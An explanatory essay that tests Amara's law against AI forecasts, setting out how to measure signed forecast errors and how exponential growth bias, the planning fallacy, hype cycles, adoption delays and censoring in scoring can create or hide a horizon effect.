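# Are AI forecasts too fast in the short run and too slow in the long run?

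## The claim and how it would be tested

Amara's law is the observation that people overestimate what a new technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. Roy Amara (1925–2007) was an American engineer and forecaster. According to Boing Boing's *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP* (2008), he left the Stanford Research Institute in 1970 to become president of the Institute for the Future, a nonprofit that helps companies and governments think about the long term. Commentators and at least one head of an AI laboratory now apply the law to artificial intelligence. People have been forecasting AI for decades, and enough of the dates they named have passed to test the law by comparing their forecasts with what happened.

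No one has found the text in which Amara first stated the idea. The columnist Matt Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, includes an account by Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara for more than a decade from 1984. Saffo expected the first instance to be in a report from the 1960s or perhaps the 1970s. Amara did not name the law after himself, was uneasy when others did, and thought of it as a heuristic. Saffo also pointed out that vaguer versions go back to the early 1900s, and that research on how innovations spread had dealt with the same lag since the early 1960s. He thought Amara's own contribution was to state the idea crisply and tie it to business forecasting. The law as handed down does not specify how many years the short run or the long run lasts.

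Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in October 2024 that AI may be "overhyped in the near term" but was "still massively underrated in the long term", according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (2024). He took the same position at the SXSW London festival, according to heise online's *Nobel Prize winner*. After DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten champions at the board game Go, Ridley predicted that in ten years reports would describe how self-driving cars had disappointed, and that ten years after that such pessimism would look foolish.

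Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), a column from the magazine IEEE Micro, gives a more cautious reading. It attributes early errors to economic friction and late ones to changes that accumulate. It argues that the long-run impact of large language models will come from how firms reorganise around them, which nobody can forecast. This claim is weaker than Amara's, because a forecaster who fails to foresee the form of a change can still estimate its size correctly, or overestimate it.

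### How long is the short run?

People who repeat the law disagree about the years. In the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*, Bill Gates wrote that people expect too much change over two years and too little over ten, according to the quotation collection WIST (2023). Ridley says people expect too much in the first ten years, too little in the first 20, and get it about right at 15. The two versions contradict each other at ten years, where Gates's implies that forecasts are too low and Ridley's that they are too high, so someone who accepted both could count any error in a ten-year forecast as confirmation of the law.

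A fair test therefore has to define the short run and the long run before anyone looks at the outcomes. The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. Here a short horizon is up to two years, a medium one is two to ten, and a long one is more than ten. These limits match the years that Gates named, but they are a convention, and other researchers have used different ones, such as five and ten years. A finding that disappears when a limit moves by a year or so is weak.

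### Two claims and their rivals

Amara's law consists of two claims, that forecasts overshoot at short horizons and that they undershoot at long ones. A forecast overshoots if it predicts more progress, or an earlier date, than what happened, and undershoots if it predicts less progress or a later date. Either claim can be false while the other is true. If two-year forecasts of AI turn out accurate or too low, the short-run claim is wrong for AI, however forecasts for 2050 turn out. Proof that this year's expectations were inflated would not show that expectations for the 2040s are too modest.

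The long-run half of the claim is much harder to check because the forecasts take so long to resolve. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, makes this point and asks whether people who do well on short and medium forecasts also do well on long ones. Until this is known, a good record on two-year forecasts is only weak evidence about the same forecaster's twenty-year forecasts.

A record of AI forecasts could also show something quite different from Amara's law:

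| Pattern | Short horizons | Long horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Amara's law | Overshoot | Undershoot |
| Amara's law reversed | Undershoot | Overshoot |
| Overshoot throughout | Overshoot | Overshoot |
| Undershoot throughout | Undershoot | Undershoot |
| No bias, wider error with distance | Small misses in both directions | Large misses in both directions |
| Bias by subject | Depends on the subject | Depends on the subject |

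Research on technology forecasts in general offers some support for the idea that forecast errors grow with the time horizon. A 2012 review by Mullins, cited in *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015), found that short-term forecasts usually do better than long-term ones. Fye and coworkers (2013), as reported in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), measured the difference using forecasts that named the year of a technological event. About 38–39% of forecasts succeeded for events one to five years ahead, and the share was no lower at six to ten years, but it was 14% at 11 years or more.

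These figures fit Amara's law and its reverse equally well, because a success rate counts a forecast that was ten years too early and one that was ten years too late as the same kind of failure. The rate can therefore fall steeply for longer-range forecasts whether the misses are mostly too early, mostly too late or evenly split.

Some evidence also supports the last row of the table. Albright (2002), a study described in the same paper on military technologies, checked forecasts made in 1967 about the year 2000. Those on computers and communication were about 80% correct, and those in every other field were less than about 50% correct. All the forecasts looked 33 years ahead, so the length of the horizon cannot explain the gap. *Forecasting AI Progress* contains a similar contrast. Tetlock and Gardner put the limit of geopolitical forecasting at roughly five years, while Moore's law was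 a strong guide to progress in semiconductors for nearly 50 years.

Differences of this kind can be mistaken for an effect of the forecast horizon. Suppose most two-year questions about AI concern test scores and most twenty-year questions concern jobs. If forecasters are too cautious about scores and too bold about jobs, whatever the horizon, the record will look like Amara's law in reverse.

### Measuring a miss

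Many AI forecasts concern benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers, which lets researchers compare AI systems, usually by the percentage they get right. One can ask a forecaster what the best score will be on a certain date, or on what date the best score will reach a certain level. Each question has its own signed error, meaning the size of the miss together with its direction:

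Level error = forecast score − score reached

Date error = date reached − date forecast

The order of subtraction differs between the two cases so that a positive number always means an overshoot and a negative number an undershoot.

In an invented example, the best AI system scores 20% on a test today, and a forecaster expects the best score to be 60% in two years. Two years later, it is 80%. The level error is 60 − 80 = −20 percentage points, so the forecast was too low.

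Converting those 20 points into months requires knowing when the score passed 60%. If it rose steadily from 20% to 80% over the 24 months, it gained 2.5 points a month and passed 60% in month 16. The forecast was for month 24, so the date error is 16 − 24 = −8 months. But scores often jump when a company releases a new model. If the score had stayed near 20% until a release in month 21 pushed it past 60%, the error would be −3 months, even though the final score would still be 80%.

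One can also measure the date error at the score the system reached. The forecaster expected a gain of 40 points in 24 months. At that pace, the score would have reached 80% in month 36. It reached 80% in month 24, so the date error is −12 months. The same forecast and result can therefore give a miss of three, eight or twelve months, depending on the path of the scores and the level at which one measures, though the direction is the same in each case. With steady progress, the date error is the level error divided by the monthly pace, so a 20-point miss is a much larger date error on a test where scores rise slowly than on one where they rise quickly.

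Date errors also cannot be calculated for events that have not happened yet, because there is no actual date to compare with the forecast. Statisticians call this censoring.

Signed error also differs from accuracy, which ignores direction. Two forecasts that miss by +20 and −20 points have an average signed error of zero, although both were poor. Testing Amara's law requires signed error, but much of the published work on forecasting reports only accuracy.

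### Medians and probabilities

Most forecasters are unsure when an event will happen, so they often give a median date, by which they think it has a 50% chance of having happened. Surveys then commonly take the median of these dates across respondents, so that half gave an earlier date and half a later one. If the group's median date for some achievement is 2030 and it happens in 2027, the date error is −3 years.

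A single event that arrives before its median forecast date is weak evidence of bias, because a forecaster whose median is 2030 has already given a 50% chance to an earlier date. Over many events, about half should arrive before their median dates if the forecasts are unbiased. If 80 out of 100 did, the forecasts as a group were too slow. Those 80 events would not be 80 independent pieces of evidence, though, because a single advance in language models can bring dozens of achievements forward at once.

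Other forecasts give a probability that something will happen by a deadline. The resolution is a ruling on the outcome, made after the deadline under rules that the organisers fixed in advance. These forecasts are usually graded with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that some AI system will pass a test by December. The score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if one does and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if none does. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

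Squaring the error removes its sign, so a forecaster who gave 80% to a breakthrough that never came would also score 0.64, despite making the opposite mistake. Subtracting the outcome from the probability without squaring keeps the sign, giving −0.8 in one case and +0.8 in the other, and the results can be averaged over many questions. If the forecasts average 30% and 45% of the events happen, the forecasts were 15 points too low on average. The sign has to be reversed for questions where "yes" means less progress, such as whether AI systems will still fail a certain test next year.

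### Capability and deployment

Capability is what an AI system can do. Deployment is what people and organisations use, how much they use it and for what. Amara's wording, as Boing Boing quotes it, concerned "the effect of a technology", and most effects depend on use. The Digitopoly column also treats the law as being about use. MP3 compression worked early on, but legal streaming needed licences, payment systems and some two decades to reorganise the music business. Forecasts of adoption and jobs are therefore closer to what Amara meant than forecasts of benchmark scores, although people cite the law about both.

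The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that outrageously wrong predictions often come from jumping between development and deployment. He estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically needs 20 years or more to spread widely and hardware longer still, while reshaping the economy has taken over 50 years of large-scale use. Hype, which he counts as a separate time scale, moves much faster. He heard a talk about a self-driving car on a freeway near Munich in 1987. In 2026 Waymo, the leading American driverless taxi company, had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny number compared with the city's other cars. A 1987 forecast that a car would be able to drive itself should therefore score much better than a forecast that most cars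 soon would.

Someone can also expect AI capabilities to advance quickly but their economic effects to arrive slowly. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in capabilities is already under way. But they call economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. If they are right, forecasts from the 2020s could underestimate capabilities and overestimate economic growth over the same period.

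Different measures of AI capability can give different results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a "task time horizon", which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. (This is unrelated to a forecast horizon.) In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from models' benchmark scores with figures from real work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A forecast that matched the benchmark-based estimates would be far too high for work inside the companies. Whether it counts as accurate depends on which quantity its author set out to forecast.

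## Why forecast error might change direction with distance

A common explanation for Amara's law is that people expect linear progress while technology grows exponentially. Other explanations include hype, optimism about one's own plans, and the time firms need to reorganise. Most of these mechanisms imply the same direction of error at every horizon. Such a mechanism can explain why forecasts are too fast or too slow, but explaining the reversal that Amara described requires a second one.

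### Straight lines and exponential curves

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) applies the straight-line explanation to AI. It starts from the premise that people tend to predict linear change, and suggests that AI may be another exponential process they have failed to understand. If capabilities double every seven months, they more than triple each year. If that trend continued to 2030, systems would be roughly 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4, though the paper leaves open whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

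A little algebra shows what error a straight-line forecaster would make. Measure progress from today, in multiples of today's level, so that a value of 1 means the level has doubled. Something that grows exponentially at rate g will have progressed by e^(gt) − 1 after t years, where e is about 2.718. A forecaster who expects a steady gain of b per year predicts bt. The signed error is then:

Level error = bt − (e^(gt) − 1)

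The curve initially rises at rate g. If the forecaster has judged the current pace correctly, b equals g, and the line starts with the same slope as the curve. The curve then steepens while the line stays straight, so straight-line thinking alone makes the forecast too low at every horizon, whether a month, a year or 20 years. If b is less than g, the forecast is lower still.

To overshoot first, the forecaster has to make a second mistake and exaggerate the current pace, so that b exceeds g. The line then starts out above the curve, and the curve crosses it exactly once. With g = 0.5, which means doubling about every 17 months, and b = 1, the figures are:

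| Years ahead | Forecast | Actual progress | Level error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.65 | +0.35 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.7 | +0.3 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | about 0 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 11.2 | −6.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 147 | −137 |

This is Amara's pattern. The errors in timing also change sign. The forecaster expects the first doubling after one year, but it takes 1.4 years, and expects a gain of 5 after five years, but it takes only 3.6. The early overshoot never reaches 0.4, while the later undershoot grows without limit, so an average over all horizons would hide the early error.

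The crossing point depends on how much the forecaster exaggerates the current rate of progress. It comes after about eight months with b = 0.6 and after 4.7 years with b = 2. In Ridley's version of the law it comes after 15 years, which at this growth rate would require a forecaster who thinks current progress is about 240 times as fast as it is. For a technology that grows at a rate of 0.1, doubling about every seven years, thinking progress is 2.3 times as fast as it is would be enough. The straight-line account can therefore fit Ridley's timing for a slow technology. For one that doubles every year or two, it predicts a crossing within a few years unless the initial exaggeration is absurdly large.

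### Getting the rate wrong

Many forecasters understand compounding but have the wrong growth rate. If someone assumes k times the true rate g, they predict progress of e^(kgt) − 1 after t years. With g = 0.5 and k = 0.5, the forecast after one year is 0.28, when actual progress is 0.65. After five years it is 2.5 against 11.2, and after ten years it is 11.2 against 147. With k = 1.5, the forecast is too high throughout, at 1.1 against 0.65 after one year and 41.5 against 11.2 after five.

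The argument holds not only for exponential growth but for any path of actual progress A(t) that keeps rising, including the S-shaped path of many benchmark scores. A forecaster who has the right path but assumes k times the true speed predicts A(kt). This forecast is too low at every horizon if k is below 1 and too high at every horizon if k is above 1. If an event happens T years from now, the forecaster expects it after T/k years, so the date error is T − T/k, which grows in proportion to T. Errors that grow with the horizon but keep the same sign therefore suggest that forecasters had the rate wrong, and they are evidence against Amara's law.

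### Experiments on exponential growth

Psychologists and economists use the term "exponential growth bias" for the neglect of compounding. Someone with this bias might say that ten years of 7% growth add up to 70%, when the total is 97%. In the standard early experiment, from 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue exponential series by intuition. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, illustrate the difficulty with an index that runs 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 from 1971 to 1975. The best prediction for 1980 is 22,026.

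Wagenaar and Sagaria found that a simple rule described the answers well. Where the true series multiplies by e^b each year, people multiplied by αe^(βb), with β at about 0.20 for most people who saw numbers and 0.04 for those who saw graphs. With α at 1 and β at 0.20, the rule predicts about 400 for 1980, and it is already too low in the first year, giving 181 for 1976 instead of 403. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, describe the same behaviour as applying a constant but underestimated growth factor. This error in the rate makes forecasts too low at every horizon. When α is a little above 1, as it sometimes was, the rule overestimates very slow growth, again at every horizon.

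Jones (1984) disputed the rule in *Perception of inflation*, arguing that people extrapolate polynomials (curves built from powers such as t and t²) rather than slowed exponentials. Forecasts would be too low under either account, because a straight line or low-order polynomial fitted to a rising exponential series also falls below it as soon as the data stop.

Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, argue that the bias can explain why people underestimate both the interest rate on a loan, given its other terms, and the future value of an investment. Among households with similar characteristics, the more biased ones borrowed more and saved less. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, tested a representative sample of Americans, with incentives for correct answers, and classed about a third of them as fully biased.

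One experiment did find that errors changed direction. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) asked Americans in March 2020 to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The average answers lay almost on a straight line and were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Anyone who gets the general level about right but underestimates the growth will make this pattern of errors. However, the participants were estimating the past, while a forecaster normally knows today's value, which fixes the start of the line and leaves little room for an early overshoot.

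### From students to experts

The participants in these experiments were mostly students and members of the public, working by intuition on problems with a known answer. Timmers and Wagenaar, in their experiment with falling series, gave people 30 seconds per problem and told them not to use formal mathematics. AI researchers can calculate, and they often think in doubling times and plot their data on logarithmic scales, where steady exponential growth appears as a straight line.

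Thinking in doubling times and using logarithmic scales both seem to help. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, subjects estimated the spread of a disease. Of those told that cases were growing by 26% a day, 90% underestimated the result, compared with 67% of those told that cases doubled every three days. The median answers were 15,000 and 256,000 respectively, while the correct answer in both cases was close to a million. The 122 participants in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* underestimated most when they saw epidemic data on a linear scale and came much closer to the target on a logarithmic one. However, Lammers and colleagues cite earlier studies that also found the bias among people with more mathematical training.

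Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, described making this mistake when he reviewed his own predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He had not fully appreciated that, with steady progress on a logarithmic scale, a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%. He had treated the rise from 2% to 4% more like one from 10% to 12%.

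The larger difficulty in applying the experiments to experts is that Timmers and Wagenaar told people to assume that nothing would stop the trend, while AI forecasters have to judge that for themselves. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data on task time horizons and found that the inflection point, after which growth slows, had already passed. METR's own fits had put it far in the future. Ge and colleagues were trying to show that exponential forecasts are fragile and did not offer a rigorous forecast of their own. If exponential growth continued, a forecaster who used their curve would guess too low, and by more at longer horizons, even if they understood compounding. So expert forecasts that were too low would be consistent with exponential growth bias but would not show that the bias caused the error.

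### Optimism about one's own plans

The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own project to finish on schedule despite knowing that similar projects usually finish late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses. The 33 who finished before the researchers stopped keeping records had predicted an average of 33.9 days and took an average of 55.5. About 30% of the students finished by the date they had predicted. When asked to assume that everything would go as badly as it could, the students predicted an average of 48.6 days, and fewer than half finished even by then.

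A second study covered tasks that students meant to finish within a week. School projects took 10.7 days instead of the predicted 5.8, and other tasks, such as fixing a bicycle, took 9.2 days instead of 5.0. On average, the students were 74% sure they would finish their school projects by the dates they had predicted, but 37% did.

To find out why, the researchers had another group think aloud while predicting. About 71% of their remarks concerned plans for the task and only 7% concerned past experience. In a further experiment, students who had to work out how their past experience applied to the current assignment were 0.1 days too optimistic on average, compared with 1.3 days in a control group. Their errors were just as large, but were split evenly between too optimistic and too pessimistic.

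In the last study, the most useful one for AI forecasts, another 123 students predicted when members of the control group would finish their assignments. The assignments took 6.8 days on average. The people doing them had predicted 5.5 days and the observers predicted 8.5, so the two groups erred in opposite directions while looking the same distance ahead. If this carries over to AI, company leaders will tend to predict dates that are too early for their own products, and outside panels will tend to predict dates that are too late, at any horizon.

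None of these tasks lasted more than a few months, so the experiments can't show what happens over ten years. Buehler and colleagues mention some longer projects. In 1871, Canada promised British Columbia a railway by 1881, but finished it in 1885. In 1957, the planners of the Sydney Opera House expected to complete it early in 1963, but it opened in 1973. These are famous failures, not a fair sample, but like the theses, they finished later than predicted. If delays grow in proportion to the planned duration, the planning fallacy is another constant error in the rate, with k above 1, and forecasts overshoot at every horizon.

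The evidence on the planning fallacy is also mixed. *Self-regulation of time* reports that researchers disagree about whether people generally underestimate or overestimate how long tasks take.

The planning fallacy could explain the early overestimates that straight-line thinking doesn't account for. Forecasters can often base a forecast for next year on somebody's plans, but they can rarely do so for 20 years ahead. Optimism about plans could therefore make short-run forecasts too fast, and neglect of compounding could make long-run forecasts too slow. Anyone who explains Amara's law this way has to show that the same forecasters have both biases.

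### Hype cycles

In a hype cycle, expectations for a new technology rise to a peak, collapse when it disappoints, and recover as useful products appear. The cycle describes how optimism varies with the date a forecast is made, not directly with how far ahead it looks. Someone forecasting at the peak is likely to be too optimistic about both the next two years and the next 20, and someone forecasting at the low point is likely to be too pessimistic about both.

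Ridley's prediction about self-driving cars has this structure. Enthusiasts overestimate the technology and pessimists underestimate it, but the two groups write a decade apart and could both be making ten-year forecasts. In hindsight, their errors would then look like Amara's law even though the forecast horizon was the same.

Telling the two apart requires comparing short and long forecasts that the same people made at the same time. A collection with many short forecasts from years of excitement and many long ones from years of disappointment would show Amara's pattern even if distance had no effect on forecast error.

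### Delays before a technology pays off

Firms often have to retrain staff, redesign processes and build new software before a new technology makes them more productive. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that national accounts measure these investments poorly. Official figures therefore understate productivity growth in the early years, when firms are putting resources into assets that the statistics leave out. They overstate it later, when firms benefit from them. After correcting for investments related to computer hardware and software, the level of US total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) was 15.9% above the official measure at the end of 2017.

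This can create Amara's pattern without any error by the forecaster. If the official growth figures served as the outcome, a perfect forecast of true productivity growth would seem too high in the early years and too low in the later ones. A forecast of the productivity level would not necessarily show the same pattern. The official level was still too low in 2017, decades after firms began using computers, so a perfect forecast of the true level would still have seemed too high.

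The early dip in productivity can also be real. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used US Census Bureau data on manufacturers for 2017 and 2021 and found that firms that adopted industrial AI lost productivity at first and gained later. The paper attributes the losses to costly adjustment as well as mismeasurement, because the firms held more unfinished goods, invested in robots and shed workers. Early adopters that got through the losses grew faster on average.

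Even a real delay does not reverse the sign of the error by itself. If a forecaster has the right path of adoption but overlooks a delay of d years, everything arrives d years late, at short and long horizons alike. For the sign to change, the forecaster must also underestimate the growth that follows. Suppose actual growth begins after d years at rate g, while the forecaster expects it to begin at once at the lower rate kg. The two paths meet when kgt = g(t − d), which gives:

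Crossing point = d / (1 − k)

A forecaster who overlooks a two-year delay and assumes a growth rate 20% too low will overshoot for ten years and undershoot after that. This timing doesn't depend on the true growth rate, so the switch can come this late even for a fast-growing technology. In the straight-line model, that would require huge exaggeration. Overlooking a delay while underestimating growth is probably the most plausible explanation for Amara's law in forecasts of adoption and economic effects. It matters little for benchmark scores, because researchers can test a new model as soon as they have it.

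### Expecting a return to the old trend

When progress speeds up, forecasters have to decide whether the new pace will last. Todd faced this choice in early 2025, when it was unclear whether AI would stay on the faster trend it had followed since 2024 or return to the older one. Many of his forecasts were about halfway between the two. Progress stayed on the faster trend, which he gives as a major reason his forecasts were too slow.

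Suppose the old growth rate was 0.3, the new one is 0.5, and a forecaster uses 0.4. If the new rate persists, the forecast after two years is 1.2 and actual progress is 1.7. After ten years, the forecast is 54 and actual progress is 147. The forecast is too low at every horizon because it uses 80% of the true rate. Another forecaster might expect growth to continue at the new rate for two more years and then return to the old rate. That forecast would be right at two years and too low at ten, which matches Amara's law in the long run but not in the short run.

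Hedging between the trends was reasonable. If the acceleration had been temporary and the old rate had returned at once, the halfway forecast would have been too high at every horizon. After a slowdown, a forecaster who expects the earlier, faster pace to return will forecast too much progress if it does not. Whether a forecast is too high or too low therefore depends on whether progress last sped up or slowed down, and on whether the change persisted. Forecasts from a single period of acceleration, such as 2024 to 2026, are not enough to distinguish this effect from a general tendency to underestimate AI.

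### The predictions side by side

| Mechanism | Short horizons (up to two years) | Long horizons (over ten years) | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line forecast, current pace judged correctly | Slight undershoot | Large undershoot | Forecasts of exponential growth are too high at any horizon |
| Straight-line forecast, current pace exaggerated | Overshoot, if the crossing comes after two years | Undershoot, if the crossing comes before ten years | The same forecasters are not too high at short horizons |
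| Growth rate too low by a constant factor | Undershoot | Larger undershoot | The error changes sign with distance |
| Planning fallacy | Overshoot | Overshoot, if it persists | People forecast their own projects no earlier than outsiders do |
| Hype cycle | Overshoot at the peak, undershoot at the low point | The same sign as at short horizons | Short and long forecasts from the same date miss in opposite directions |
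| Overlooked delay in adoption | Overshoot | Overshoot | Adoption and its effects arrive on time or early |
| Overlooked delay, and later growth underestimated | Overshoot | Undershoot, if the crossing comes before ten years | Adoption forecasts have the same sign of error at all horizons |
| Expected return to an older, slower trend | Undershoot, if the acceleration lasts | Larger undershoot, if the acceleration lasts | Forecasts are not too low although the faster trend continues |

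## How scoring can create or hide a horizon effect

A horizon effect in a record of AI forecasts can come from the grading rather than the forecasters. This can happen when a reviewer grades 20-year forecasts after five years or collects only predictions that something will happen.

### A perfect forecaster who looks too slow

Suppose there are 1,000 technological milestones, and each has the same chance of arriving in any given month until it arrives. The waiting times follow an exponential distribution, and the chance that a milestone arrives within t years is 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is the median wait in years. A forecaster correctly gives a median of 20 years for every milestone.

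The chance of arrival within five years is 1 − 2^(−5/20), or 15.9%, so after five years about 159 milestones have arrived. All of them came before their median dates, which are still 15 years away. A reviewer who looks only at these 159 will conclude that every forecast was too slow, by an average of 17.6 years.

If the correct median is two years instead, 823 milestones have arrived after five years. Of these, 500 came in the first two years, so 61% were early. The same calculation for other medians gives:

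| Correct median | Arrived after five years | Share of arrivals before the median date | Average date error of arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 823 | 61% | −0.2 years |
| 5 years | 500 | 100% | −2.8 years |
| 10 years | 293 | 100% | −7.6 years |
| 20 years | 159 | 100% | −17.6 years |

Censoring makes the forecaster seem to underestimate progress by more as the horizon grows, even though the forecaster made no mistakes. The milestones that have not arrived yet are the slow ones, and they have no date errors to score.

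Censoring can also make a forecaster who is too fast at every horizon look like an example of Amara's law. Suppose milestones typically take three times as long as the forecaster expects. After five years, 439 of the milestones forecast to take two years have arrived, slightly more than half of them late. Only 56 of those forecast to take 20 years have arrived, all of them early. A reviewer who scores only the milestones that have arrived would conclude that the forecaster was slightly too fast at the short horizon and much too slow at the long one.

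In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) demonstrated the problem by simulating forecasts of 100,000 random events. Each forecast gave the event's exact probability. When Lehmann checked the forecasts before all the deadlines had passed, events still seemed to happen more often than forecast, and the gap closed only after the last deadline.

A few questions can distort a large collection. Lehmann also examined 2,018 yes-or-no questions that Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, had settled by August 2024. Only 35 had deadlines still to come, and these had settled because the event had already happened. Including them raised the frequency of events at a given forecast probability by 1.47 percentage points. Metaculus corrects for this in its public track record.

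The effect was much stronger in a small set of Metaculus questions that asked for the date of some development in AI. In *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, Dillon found that seven of 41 had resolved by the time of the analysis, six of them earlier than predicted. But forecasters had given 11 of the 41 at least a 25% chance of resolving by then. Even the lowest reading of their probabilities implied that nearly six of those 11 would resolve, and only four did. The resolved questions alone suggest that the forecasts were too slow, while the full set weakly suggests that they were too fast.

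Testing language models on past questions creates a related problem, because a model can sometimes deduce the answer from the fact that the question can already be graded. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question could be graded in 2025, the answer had to be no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published collection and 10% in another could be answered this way.

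Selecting forecasts by their outcomes can make a worse forecaster look better, even when every outcome is known. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated an ideal forecaster and an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of the ideal forecasts. Over all cases, the ideal forecaster missed by 0.64 on average and the extremist by 2.51. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the ideal forecaster missed by 1.35 and the extremist by only 1.16. A review of AI forecasts that starts from the year's most surprising breakthroughs will similarly favour people who always predict breakthroughs. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping forecasts by what the forecaster said, not by what happened.

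### Counting events that are still pending

The simplest remedy is to fix a date and compare the number of events that forecasters expected by then with the number that happened. The forecaster with the correct 20-year median gave each of the 1,000 milestones a 15.9% chance of arriving within five years, and so expected 159 to arrive. Since 159 did arrive, the signed error is zero.

For yes-or-no questions, this means leaving out every question whose deadline is after the scoring date, even if it has already settled. Paleka and colleagues state the rule as keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be verified by the scoring date.

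Following the rule can mean a long wait. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published probabilities of large earthquakes in California over the next 30 years. In 2019 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck an area where the survey had given a less than 10% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7, but a fair check of the whole set of forecasts has to wait until 2038. Lehmann points out that if the survey had published a probability for each year, researchers could have checked the forecasts at any time.

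Another remedy is to use a likelihood, which measures how probable a forecast made the things that happened. For a milestone that arrived after y years, the relevant quantity is f(y), the probability density that the forecast gave to that moment. For a milestone still pending after c years, all anyone knows is that it took longer than c, so the relevant quantity is 1 − F(c), where F(c) is the forecast probability of arrival by then. Taking logarithms gives:

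Score = −log f(y) if the milestone has arrived, and −log(1 − F(c)) if it is pending

In the example, the 159 milestones that had arrived took 2.4 years on average. Someone who ignored the pending milestones would infer a median of 1.7 years for all 1,000. Scoring only the arrivals gives this badly wrong forecast 1.89 and the correct one 3.45, where lower is better. Including the pending milestones reverses the ranking, with 0.69 for the correct forecast and 2.03 for the wrong one.

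The likelihood also recovers the right median. For exponential waiting times, the best estimate of the average wait is the total time all milestones have been pending, divided by the number that have arrived. The 159 milestones that arrived took a combined 386 years, and the other 841 have been pending for a combined 4,205 years. Dividing the total of 4,591 years by 159 gives an average wait of 28.9 years, which corresponds to a median of 20 years.

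A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the likelihood score is proper and that several popular alternatives, including a common version of the Brier score, are not.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) describes a Brier score that remains proper when some events are still pending. Suppose a reviewer wants to score five-year probabilities, but half the questions opened six years ago and half only three years ago. An event that took one year can appear in both halves, while one that took four years can appear only in the older half. The method therefore gives one-year events half weight and four-year events full weight to correct for this imbalance.

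These methods assume that the scoring date is unrelated to the events. That is false if someone reviews old forecasts because AI has just advanced sharply.

No method can test the part of a forecast that lies beyond the scoring date. Two forecasters might agree about the next five years, while only one of them thinks that any milestone not reached by then will never arrive. Jonkers and colleagues show that proper scores cannot distinguish two such forecasts. A reviewer who scores a 20-year forecast after five years therefore learns only how good its first five years were, so the result belongs with the evidence on medium horizons.

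### Ledgers of predictions

Collections of public predictions usually have the opposite bias. Their entries take the form "X by year Y", and the compiler marks a hit if X happens by then and a miss if it does not. A miss means the forecast was too fast. If X happens years early, the compiler still marks a hit, so no forecast is counted as too slow.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a small example. In September 2026 it listed 11 predictions, five of which had settled as one hit and four misses. The hit was a prediction that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The only other verdicts were "on track" and "pending", so there was no verdict for events that happened earlier than predicted.

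In such a ledger, a forecaster who always gives the correct median date will miss half the time, and each miss will look like overshoot. If waiting times are exponential, even a forecaster whose dates are three times as far away as the correct medians will miss 12.5% of the time, and those misses will also look like overshoot. The 87.5% hit rate would reveal the undershoot if we knew the dates were meant as medians, but people rarely attach a probability to a bold public claim.

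Still, a high enough share of misses is informative. *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, a tally of claims about lab-grown meat, found that 10 of 90 resolved predictions came true. Most of the 90 were from companies in the business. If the companies thought their predictions more likely than not to come true, 80 misses is strong evidence that they expected progress too soon. The tally can't show whether forecasts for the 2040s are too slow.

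Censoring also affects ledgers of predictions. A prediction that something will happen by 2029 can be scored as a hit as soon as it happens, but as a miss only after 2029 ends. In a young ledger, the settled predictions with near dates therefore include both hits and misses, while those with distant dates are all hits. Readers could mistake this for evidence that people are too optimistic only about the near future.

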